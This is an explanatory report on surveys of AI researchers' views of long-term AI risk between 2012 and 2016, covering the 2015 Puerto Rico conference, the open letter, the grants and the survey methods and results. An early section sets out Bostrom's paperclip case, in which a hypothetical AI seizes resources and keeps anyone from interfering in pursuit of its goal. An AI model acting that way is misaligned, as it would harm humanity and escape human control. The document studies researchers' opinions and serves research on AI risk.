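# Survey evidence on AI researchers' attitudes toward long-term risk, 2012–2016

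## The 2015 conference, the grants and the claim that opinion changed

Long-term AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence at or above human level will do lasting harm to humanity, including extinction. Between 2012 and 2016, three surveys asked AI researchers when they expected machines to reach or pass that level, and two also asked whether the result would be good or bad. In January 2015, after the first survey and before the other two, a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, brought leading AI researchers together with the few people who then worked on long-term risk. Some attendees soon described it as the point when the mainstream of the field began to take the subject seriously. Nobody designed the surveys to test that claim, but they are the closest thing to a record of what researchers thought before and after the conference.

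### The worry, and how researchers regarded it

The most detailed statement of the worry in those years was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Bostrom argued that machines might pass quickly from human level to far above it, and that the first machine to do so could be extremely powerful and have goals that conflict with human interests. The argument does not assume that the machine is malicious. In one of Bostrom's simplified cases, which appears in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an AI that runs a factory has the final goal of making paperclips, and it turns the planet and then whatever else it can reach into paperclips. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so a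 goal that looks harmless can still be fatal to the people who depend on those resources.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that was then considering the subject as a possible cause for donors, called this line of argument highly speculative but plausible enough to prepare for. Its staff listed several things they did not know, including how fast AI would move from below human level to above it and whether advanced systems would act as agents with goals.

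Few AI researchers engaged with long-term risk before 2015. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave several reasons in an interview summarised in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He said that harm from advanced machines had long been a theme of science fiction and of a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Some researchers heard talk of risk as a technophobic attack on their field. Most had more immediate problems to work on, he said, and there was no technical framework for studying long-term risks rigorously. Scott Alexander recalled in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, that outsiders who raised the risk around 2007 were usually told to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed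 in it.

In 2008–09 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. As Russell remembered it, the panel mainly concluded that the technology was too far off to matter yet. The panel's own words, which GiveWell reprinted, are a little more favourable. Its members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines, but they shared a sense that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Before any change in opinion, the subject had low standing and received little attention, though some senior people were already interested.

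### The meeting and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer organisation in Boston led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, held the conference from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 80 people came, according to the Institute's review of its year, *2015* (Conn, 2015). The organising committee included Russell, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the research directors Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft (full list in Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for the event. The guests included Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, the machine-learning researchers Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and people who had worried about long-term risk for years, such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

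After a morning of overview talks, the conference held a half-day session on each of four themes: the economic effects of AI, how and when human-level AI might come, whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", and the law and ethics of autonomous systems. A researcher could therefore attend with no particular interest in superintelligence. The organisers admitted no journalists and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission. These rules probably made the discussion franker, but they also mean that what is known about the mood of the meeting comes mainly from people who were pleased with it.

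The meeting produced an open letter, with a longer document on research priorities attached. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatories when *AI Magazine* printed the text that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Early signatories included Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning, the method behind most of the field's recent progress. The total doesn't measure opinion in the field, because the signatories also included people who described themselves as students, artists, futurists, physicists and much else.

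The letter they signed was mild. It recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and contains the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, which come up in the attached document among many other topics. GiveWell was understandably unsure how far the signatories saw themselves as endorsing work on loss of control. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the writer Ramez Naam quotes Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and an early signatory, dismissing the popular fear of AI on the ground that "it equates intelligence with autonomy". LeCun, another signatory, described reporters' questions about a coming singularity as fit for science fiction, but also thought that even a very unlikely and distant danger deserved some thought and some precautions. People could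 therefore sign the letter with almost any view of the risk, unless they thought the whole topic deserved contempt.

### The money

On 15 January CSER (2015) announced that Musk was giving $10 million for a worldwide grants programme, which the Future of Life Institute would run. Most of the money was to go to technical research and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy. Musk gave the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

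The Institute called for proposals and received nearly 300, or over 300 according to GiveWell, which put the total requested at almost $100 million. On 1 July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winning teams, which were to share about $7 million over three years. Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 after its staff concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The staff described the call as the first formal one in the field and the first to seek out mainstream academics for such work.

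Some of the projects had much more to do with long-term risk than others. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar 2015), the Institute's press release, lists examples ranging from a study of how to keep superintelligent systems in line with human values to studies of AI's economic effects and of human control over weapons. Three teams worked on how machines could learn people's preferences by watching them. Manuela Veloso, a past president of AAAI, won a grant for systems that explain their decisions, and Dietterich won one for systems that can tell when a situation is new to them. Computer scientists could do most of this work without holding any view about human extinction. Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, possibly because strong applicants from leading institutions had dropped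 out between rounds.

Nearly 300 proposals is a striking response to a new call on an unusual subject, and it shows that many people were willing to put their names to such work once funding was available. It is much weaker evidence of what they had believed in December 2014, or of what the thousands who did not apply believed.

### Three versions of the claim

Nate Soares made the clearest claim at the time that opinion had changed. Soares directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Berkeley group that had worked on long-term risk for years. "As far as I can tell, the turning point occurred in January 2015," Soares wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015). By this account, fewer than five people had been working full-time on aligning AI with human aims a year earlier, and the long-term questions were not part of mainstream discussion. Soares had flown to Puerto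 Rico expecting to answer objections, but found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that serious challenges lay ahead. Soares predicted that 2015 would be seen as the year AI researchers began to consider those challenges seriously.

Soares attended the conference, so his account carries some weight, but he wrote it on the eve of a fundraiser for an organisation that had just received $300,000 of the new grants. The hosts had a similar interest. Conn wrote that before the conference "relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety", and that by its end "essentially everyone had signed the open letter". The comparison is uneven because it sets the thinking of a whole field against the signatures of about 80 guests. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, were more careful and described a year of major growth in funding, research and discussion,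 all of which can increase without anyone changing their mind.

Stated in a form that a survey might help test, the claim is that AI researchers outside the small safety groups took long-term risk more seriously after January 2015 than before, and that the conference, the letter and the grants were the reason. The difficulty is that "took more seriously" can mean at least three different things.

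The claim that opinion changed can mean that researchers' private opinions changed. A researcher who in 2013 thought a disastrous outcome hardly worth considering might by 2016 have given it a real probability, or come to want more safety research. A confidential questionnaire ought to pick this up if it asks about the right opinion. As Slate Star Codex noted in a later post on the 2016 survey results, a person can expect advanced AI soon and think it safe, or expect it late and want preparation to start now. Horvitz thought that even a small chance of some of these scenarios justified proactive effort. Earlier predicted dates for human-level AI are therefore not evidence of greater worry, and support for safety research can rise while estimates of the danger stay the same.

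Researchers may instead have become willing to voice opinions they already held. Russell believed this was happening, and wrote in a passage quoted in Alexander's essay that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". If that is the whole explanation, public statements and signatures would multiply after January 2015 while answers to a confidential questionnaire did not change. Unchanged answers would therefore refute the claim that private opinion changed, but not this explanation.

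The remaining possibility is that the subject gained legitimacy, whatever individuals thought of it. A subject is legitimate in this sense when a field accepts it as proper work, so that a doctoral student can propose it without embarrassment and reviewers will judge papers about it on their merits. Legitimacy depends on what people believe their colleagues accept as well as on what they privately think. The best evidence for this version from 2015 is a set of events. MIRI pointed to AAAI's first workshop on safety and ethics, and to sessions planned for the first time at two major conferences, IJCAI and NIPS. The sitting presidents of AAAI and IJCAI both took grants. A sceptic could have concluded from these events that working on AI safety no longer damaged a career, without giving up any doubts about the subject.

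### What a before-and-after test needs

Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same population the same question before and after the event. If the wording or the population changes, the answers may differ for that reason alone. Philosophers surveyed in 2013 and engineers surveyed in 2016, for example, could give very different answers even if nobody in either group had changed their mind. An investigator can survey the same individuals both times (a panel) or draw a fresh sample from the same population each time (a repeated cross-section). A panel shows who changed their views and in which direction, while a repeated cross-section shows only the net shift, which would be enough to tell whether opinion in the field had changed. Neither design by itself would show that the conference caused the change.

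Three surveys have to serve in place of such a study. Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012–13, including the TOP100, the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. In March 2016 Etzioni asked the fellows of AAAI, whom the society elects for distinguished work, when superintelligence would arrive, and took their answers to show that experts were not worried. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the answers were entirely consistent with Bostrom's. In May and June 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Müller, Bostrom, Etzioni and Grace had all signed the open letter early, which is further evidence that a signature showed little about what a signatory believed.

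No two of these surveys drew on the same population, and the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also changed. The 2012–13 definition, which GiveWell reprinted, was a machine that could match or beat an ordinary person at most professions. Grace and colleagues defined it as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One question was nearly the same in both surveys. It asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Any comparison of opinion before and after 2015 depends mainly on this question.

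The response rate is the share of invited people who replied, which for the TOP100 was 29 of 100, or 29%. Alexander raised the concern that people who already took human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to answer the 2012–13 survey. The mean is the sum of all the answers divided by their number, and the median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size. If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%, almost entirely because of one person. A higher mean after 2015 could therefore come from a few researchers who had become very alarmed, whereas a higher median would require a shift in the middle of the group, which is the kind of change described in the claim about the mainstream.

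## What Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13 measured

Only one substantial survey recorded what AI researchers thought about long-term risk before the Puerto Rico conference. The philosopher Vincent Müller ran it with Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013, and they received 170 responses from four groups. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they reported that the respondents as a whole saw about a one in three chance that advanced AI would turn out badly for humanity. But two thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The rest came from more conventional AI researchers, who put the chance at about one in five. Their figure is the better guide to mainstream opinion before 2015, although it is based on only 55 responses.

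### Earlier polls

The oldest of the earlier polls included a question about machines taking over. Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, drew up the poll in 1972. He first used it at a ten-person meeting at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, where he gave participants one copy for the first day and another for the last, as Powell recounts in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023). The same procedure in Puerto Rico would have shown whether the guests changed their minds.

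Michie then put the questions to 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. According to *Michie Survey*, a summary by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, about half of those who answered the question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs considered the risk negligible, most of the others considered it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". "Substantial" does not correspond to a specific probability, and Michie did not report how many people skipped the question. Still, a large minority of the AI researchers who answered expressed concern four decades before the conference that is said to have made such concern respectable.

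Later polls mostly asked about dates. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 people were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence; 41% expected it to take more than 50 years and another 41% answered "never". In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with general rather than specialised abilities. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, they also asked how likely a harmful outcome would be if the first such machine came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company, and found no consensus.

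The outcome question, which matters most for comparing surveys from before and after 2015, goes back to a paper form from January 2011. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected 35 completed forms at a machine intelligence conference, a response rate of about 41%. They asked participants to assign probabilities to five kinds of consequence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". The two extremes received the most weight, and many individuals gave high probabilities to both rather than splitting into optimists and pessimists. Sandberg and Bostrom described their work as an informal poll of an already self-selected group and advised readers to take it with "a large grain of salt".

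Müller and Bostrom wanted larger samples and questions close enough to the earlier ones to show whether opinions changed over time.

### The four groups

| Group | Whom Müller and Bostrom invited | When | Invited | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, in Thessaloniki | November 2012 | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two linked conferences on AGI and its risks, in Oxford | About ten days after the conferences of December 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% |
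| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | About 250 | 26 | 10% |
| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living AI authors | May 2013 | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | | | 549 | 170 | 31% |

The groups differed a good deal in outlook. Most PT-AI participants were theorists who did no technical work, and many distrusted large claims about progress in AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, AI's best-known critic, was one of their keynote speakers and refused to fill in the questionnaire. The AGI participants believed that AI research should return to its original goal of general intelligence, and the great majority did technical work. The Greek association admits only published AI researchers. Members of the TOP100 also worked mostly on technical AI. They were older and more senior than the average academic, and many were in the United States.

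Müller and Bostrom call PT-AI and AGI the "theoretical" groups and EETN and TOP100 the "technical" ones. "Theoretical" is a poor label for AGI, given what they report about its members' work. "Conference groups" is a better name for PT-AI and AGI, because Müller had organised the meeting in Thessaloniki, and he and Bostrom had organised one of the Oxford conferences and hosted the other. People in these groups knew who the investigators were. Most of the Greek researchers and the TOP100 probably did not, but the TOP100 could guess that the investigators took the dangers seriously, because their invitation said the results would appear in a forthcoming book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

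Müller and Bostrom emailed a personal link to each person in PT-AI, AGI and the TOP100, followed by up to two reminders at ten-day intervals. They had no individual addresses for the Greek association, so they sent the request and reminders to its mailing list. The few people who belonged to more than one group received the questionnaire once, but Müller and Bostrom counted their answers in each group, so the 170 responses came from slightly fewer than 170 people. The home discipline was computer science in 107 responses and philosophy in 20.

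### The definition and the questions

The questionnaire opened by defining HLMI as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom chose a new term because they thought phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" or "singularity" would associate the survey with a particular camp. They also defined HLMI by what a machine can do, so respondents did not have to settle what intelligence is.

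The definition still drew several complaints, which appear in *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a PT-AI web page where the investigators published respondents' remarks. Rolf Pfeifer pointed out that professions come and go, so the list will look completely different by the time anything like HLMI exists. An anonymous respondent observed that "most professions" is an easier target if "scientist" counts as one profession than if it counts as hundreds. Mark Bishop thought that machines might match people in a number of separate professions without any machine being able to combine them, and as he read the definition, the only possible answer to the question about dates was "never". Müller and Bostrom later agreed that they should have been clearer about "most".

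Four questions followed. The first asked respondents to pick, from a list of 17 items, the research approaches they thought might contribute most to HLMI. It was mainly meant to make people think about what HLMI would involve before they guessed a date. Cognitive science came first with 48%, and artificial neural networks received 40%. Whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software, was picked by 46% of the AGI group and none of the TOP100. One anonymous respondent objected that the list had no entry for machine learning as a whole.

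In the second question, respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist, assuming science continued without major disruption. They could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

For the third and fourth questions, respondents were told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. The third was about superintelligence, though the form did not use the word. Respondents estimated how likely it was that, within two years and within 30 years of HLMI, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

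The fourth was the outcome question: "How positive or negative would be overall impact on humanity, in the long run?" Respondents divided 100% among "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" for human extinction and comparably permanent disasters, but the questionnaire did not define the term.

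The outcome question is conditional on HLMI, so someone who thought HLMI almost impossible could still assign a high probability to catastrophe. Tom Ziemke, one of the doubters, complained in the published comments that the form forced "non-believers" to assume HLMI would happen, and he expected this to make their answers hard to interpret. The question also covers every long-run effect of HLMI. Several respondents wrote about who would own the machines, how societies would share the wealth and what people would do without work. A person with those worries could assign a high probability to "on balance bad" without any thought of machines escaping control. The probability given to "extremely bad" is therefore the closer measure of long-term risk, though it does not show how respondents thought the catastrophe would come about. Müller and Bostrom nevertheless present the answers under the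 heading "The impact of superintelligence", which is narrower than what they asked.

### When respondents expected HLMI

These are the median years for each level of probability:

| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 as the figures for the TOP100 group. Those are the figures for all respondents together, so someone probably copied the wrong row. The same page lists PT-AI's response rate as 43%, but 43 was the number of responses.

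The groups' median years for a 50% chance of HLMI lie within ten years of one another, which is surprisingly close for groups with such different views of the field. Answers within the groups varied widely. In the TOP100, the mean year for a 50% chance was 2072, more than two decades after the median, because a few people named very distant years. The standard deviation was 110 years. Müller and Bostrom also left "never" answers out of these averages. At the 90% level there were 28 such answers, about one response in six, and counting them as very late dates would have made the median later.

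The AGI participants gave the earliest date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect early dates from people who work on AGI: those who think a project is feasible are more likely to join it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But they may also know more about the problem than anyone else, so an early date is not necessarily biased.

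The groups were much further apart on what would happen after HLMI. The median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 30 years was 90% in the AGI group, 60% in PT-AI, 55% among the Greek researchers and 50% in the TOP100. Few respondents expected a very fast transition, which was one of the possibilities that most troubled Bostrom. The median chance given for superintelligence within two years was 15% in the AGI group and 5% in the TOP100.

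### Good or bad for humanity

For the outcome question, Müller and Bostrom published means instead of medians. The column in italics below adds the two bad outcomes. The five outcomes do not always total 100 because of rounding.

| Group (mean probability, %) | Extremely bad | On balance bad | *Either bad outcome* | Neutral | On balance good | Extremely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 18 | 17 | *35* | 23 | 24 | 17 |
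| AGI | 24 | 12 | *36* | 12 | 25 | 28 |
| EETN | 6 | 13 | *19* | 20 | 30 | 31 |
| TOP100 | 8 | 13 | *21* | 19 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 18 | 13 | *31* | 17 | 28 | 24 |

The people most committed to building general AI gave the highest probability of catastrophe, 24%. They also gave 28% to an extremely good outcome, so more than half of their probability went to the two extremes, much as in the 2011 poll. The TOP100 group was less extreme, putting 60% on a good outcome of some kind, mostly "on balance good". The PT-AI group spread its probability almost evenly over the five options.

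The date by which a group expected HLMI was a poor guide to how worried it was. PT-AI and the TOP100 gave nearly the same median date for a 50% chance of HLMI, 2048 and 2050 respectively, but PT-AI's mean probability of catastrophe was more than twice as high as the TOP100's.

The TOP100's 8% is the most important number in the table for judging what changed later, but it is a mean, and a few high answers could account for most of it. Two answers of 80% could produce it even if the other 27 averaged less than 3%, in which case the typical member of the group did think the danger remote. If the 8% does reflect the typical view, then well before the conference some of the most eminent people in AI already gave human-level machines about a one in twelve chance of ending in existential catastrophe, which would be hard to square with the idea that the mainstream had dismissed the danger. Bostrom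 avoided this problem in *Superintelligence* by using medians. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to the book, notes that the book's chart of the same answers shows "renormalized median" responses, presumably the middle answer for each outcome, scaled so that the five add up to 100%. The investigators put the anonymised individual answers online, and Dafoe and Russell later used those of the TOP100 in their dispute with Etzioni.

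### Where "one in three" comes from

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom write that experts estimate the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at "about one in three". This is the 31% in the table, an average in which every response counts equally. Multiplying each group's figure by its number of responses shows how the average comes about:

(43 × 35 + 72 × 36 + 26 × 19 + 29 × 21) ÷ 170 = 5,200 ÷ 170 ≈ 31%

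PT-AI and AGI supplied 115 of the 170 responses, or 68%, and AGI alone supplied 42%. Both groups gave figures of about 35%, so they largely determine the result. With the two technical groups alone, the sum is:

(26 × 19 + 29 × 21) ÷ 55 = 1,103 ÷ 55 ≈ 20%

The difference is even larger for existential catastrophe. The two conference groups together gave it a mean probability of about 22%, and the two technical groups gave it about 7%.

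One could also weight each group by the number of people invited, assuming that non-respondents would have answered like respondents. The Greek association then counts for almost half of the total, and the chance of a bad outcome comes to about 25%. None of these weightings is correct, because the four groups overlap and are not samples of any single population, and nobody knows what share of "AI experts" each one represents. The 31% accurately describes the 170 responses, but it has no clear meaning as an estimate of what the field believed. A later survey of ordinary researchers could produce a lower figure even if they had all become more worried in the meantime.

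### The TOP100 as a baseline

Of the four groups, the TOP100 give the best picture of mainstream opinion before 2015. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), a review written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that in most surveys of this kind the participants were mostly not AI scientists, were mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or were chosen arbitrarily, for example because they attended a particular conference. He thought that only the TOP100 survey avoided all three problems. Müller and Bostrom had taken the names from a citation ranking, so nobody was selected for being interested in the future of AI or for knowing the investigators. The Greek association nearly meets the same standard, but it covers one country and only a tenth of its members replied.

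Muehlhauser was assessing forecasts of dates, and he still concluded that the experts disagreed widely and that very little was known. He recommended repeating roughly the same survey every three to five years, with more effort to get replies and perhaps with the 300 most-cited authors.

The TOP100 group has serious weaknesses as a baseline for machine-learning researchers. The ranking, from Microsoft Academic Search, counted citations over all years, which favours people with long careers and influential old papers. Machine learning was only one part of AI, and its growth after 2012 brought in many young researchers who could not have gathered enough citations to qualify by May 2013. Eminent people from across AI may have held different views from researchers publishing new machine-learning papers at the time. The group also gave only 29 answers, so one person moving from 0% to 100% on "extremely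 bad" would raise its mean by more than three percentage points.

The signed comments on the PT-AI website show some of the range of opinion among established researchers, but not which group each person belonged to. Wolfram Burgard, who works on robotics, had "no fears in this regard". Stephen Muggleton thought the fear of AI was "largely driven by sales of books and films". Bart Selman found recent progress "both exciting and somewhat concerning". Stuart Russell wrote that it was time for the field "to grow up", and he expected AI to be harder to control than engineered organisms.

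Thomas Dietterich's comment is especially useful because he later attended the Puerto Rico conference and won one of the grants. In 2012–13 he thought the chief danger was machines that act on the world by manipulating people. This would require several machines with different owners to collude, which he doubted would happen. So he had thought about the problem in some detail before the conference, and he didn't have to change his mind to do his grant project.

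### What the authors concluded

Müller and Bostrom wanted to find out how opinion was distributed, since some people were worried about superintelligence and others regarded it as science fiction. They wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also cautioned against reading too much into the surveys because of small samples, selection bias and, above all, the unreliability of such opinions. The surveys "do not let us draw any strong conclusion", he wrote in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*.

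Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts think superintelligence will probably arrive within a few decades and will quite possibly be bad for humanity, and that this "should be reason enough to do research" into its effects before it is too late. The argument does not depend much on which average one uses. Someone alarmed by a 31% chance of a bad outcome would probably still be alarmed by 20%, especially if that included a 7% chance of existential catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom also gave an argument that does not rely on the survey, which was that they knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for people.

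In either version, the call for research was the investigators' own inference. They did not ask respondents whether anyone should study the dangers, how urgent such work was, or whether they would respect a colleague who did it. A member of the TOP100 could have given catastrophe a probability of 8% and still thought in 2013 that it was far too early to work on preventing it.

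## What the 2016 survey of machine-learning authors measured

In May and June 2016, five investigators asked machine-learning researchers whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and nearly half said it should. The survey also covered AI timelines, long-run outcomes and one argument for concern about AI. Seven in ten respondents thought the problem described in that argument was at least moderately important, but more than six in ten thought working on it was less valuable at the time than working on other problems in AI.

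### The questionnaire and the people who received it

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe, Zhang and Evans, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences. The team contacted 1,634 researchers and received 352 responses between 3 May and 28 June 2016, a response rate of 21%. One paper at either conference was enough to qualify, so the survey reached many people early in their careers. The median respondent had been in the field for six years.

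The investigators tried not to attract people with strong views on AI risk. Their invitation left out the survey's content and aims. Grace (2017) recalled in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that it mentioned only "progress in the field" and an offer of money. The opening page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, promised confidentiality and estimated that the survey would take 12 minutes. Every tenth person who finished received $250. The investigators' names appeared only on the last page, where Grace and Salvatier listed their affiliation as MIRI, the long-term-risk group that Soares directed. Müller and Bostrom's invitation, by contrast, had named a forthcoming book on superintelligence.

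The questionnaire had seven steps, and the survey software gave each person a random subset of the questions. Respondents first gave dates either for HLMI or for the automation of jobs. Questions about an intelligence explosion came next, followed by the outcome question. The fourth step covered one of three subjects, among them what worried people misunderstand about AI. The fifth asked when machines would manage particular tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The sixth was about either an argument by Stuart Russell or the priority of safety research, and the last collected personal details. The number of answers therefore differs a good deal from one question to another:

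| Question | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Date of HLMI | 259 |
| Date of full automation of labour | 97 |
| Intelligence explosion (three questions) | 213 to 232 |
| Outcome question | 355 |
| Misunderstandings about AI | 118, of whom 74 explained their answer |
| Russell's argument (three questions) | Probably no more than about 180 |
| Safety-priority question | Probably no more than about 180 |

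The last two figures are inferences, because Grace and colleagues' results table gives percentages for these questions without the number of answers. In the printout, the Russell questions and the safety-priority question are both labeled "6 of 7", so each respondent probably saw only one set. An even split of 355 people would give each set about 180 answers, or fewer if some quit before the sixth step. With that many answers, chance could easily move a result near 50% by about seven percentage points in either direction.

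The outcome question received 355 answers, slightly more than the 352 responses reported in the paper, and one of the paper's demographic tables covers 406 respondents. The investigators probably applied different rules about how much of the questionnaire a person had to complete to be counted. According to Grace, about three quarters of the people who agreed to take the survey reached the outcome question.

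### A stricter definition, and dates that moved with the wording

In the 2016 survey, HLMI exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The investigators told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. The investigators had deliberately made the 2012–13 definition more demanding. Grace later explained that they feared people had taken the earlier wording to mean a fairly low level of performance.

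They also tested how much the form of a question affected the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. Separately, some people answered about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", which means that machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers:

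| | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | (not asked) |
| Chance within 50 years | (not asked) | 3% |

The investigators meant to ask about 50 years in both cases, but a typo changed the HLMI question to 40. This makes the inconsistency easy to see, because respondents who gave a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away. Those who gave a probability for 40 years should therefore have answered about 50%, but their median answer was 30%.

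The difference between the two columns is much larger. If machines can do every task, they can also do every job, so full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI. But respondents put full automation 50 years later than HLMI when asked for a number of years, and gave it a thousandth of the probability when asked for the chance of each within 20 years. The paper's headline forecasts have the same inconsistency. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which gave an even chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122.

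Bayesian Investor Blog (2017) discusses why machines might be able to do every task some 75 years before they could do every job. Some occupations, such as being queen of England, might consist mostly of having status, and the law might protect others, such as pumping petrol in New Jersey. The blogger doubted that machine-learning researchers would think of such cases when answering a survey. The order of the questions is a likelier explanation. Before respondents gave a date for full automation, they had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular hard cases may make the whole process seem further off. Even these respondents were not quite consistent, since their median date for the job they had named was 100 years away, ten years later than their median for all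 jobs.

Grace and colleagues also found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Forecasts did not clearly differ by seniority or citation count.

The dates matter here mainly because they show how much wording can affect answers. Randomly chosen groups from the same population gave dates half a century apart for two descriptions of nearly the same event. The outcome question, the Russell questions and the safety-priority question each had only one wording, so nobody knows how much a different wording would have changed the answers about risk.

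### Good or bad for humanity

Respondents to the outcome question again divided 100% probability among five long-run effects of HLMI, but the 2016 version gave an example of each extreme, "rapid growth in human flourishing" for the best and "human extinction" for the worst. Grace and colleagues published the medians. The means come from AI Impacts' report on a later survey, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

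| 2016 answers (%) | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Mean | 27 | 30 | 20 | 14 | 9 |

The medians add up to only 80% because each is the middle answer for one outcome, and different people can give the middle answer for different outcomes. (Scott Alexander's post about the survey on Slate Star Codex mistakenly lists 40% for the neutral outcome, which makes the five figures total 100%.) The means total 100%, with 57% for a good outcome and 23% for a bad one.

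The median respondent gave a 5% probability that machines of the kind the field was working towards would have the most serious outcome, an effect comparable to human extinction. The mean was nearly twice the median because a minority gave much higher figures, but the concern was not confined to that minority, since at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more.

It is harder to say how seriously to take the 5%. Grace thought that any group of scientists who gave such an estimate for their own project deserved special attention, but added that it could easily turn out to be a "misuse of small probabilities". People find it hard to tell 5% from 1% or 0.1% when they have no record of similar events, and 5% is a natural number to write for something unlikely that one doesn't want to rule out. A high number would also not necessarily have meant support for safety research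 because, as Grace pointed out, a person might expect a disaster and think the situation hopeless.

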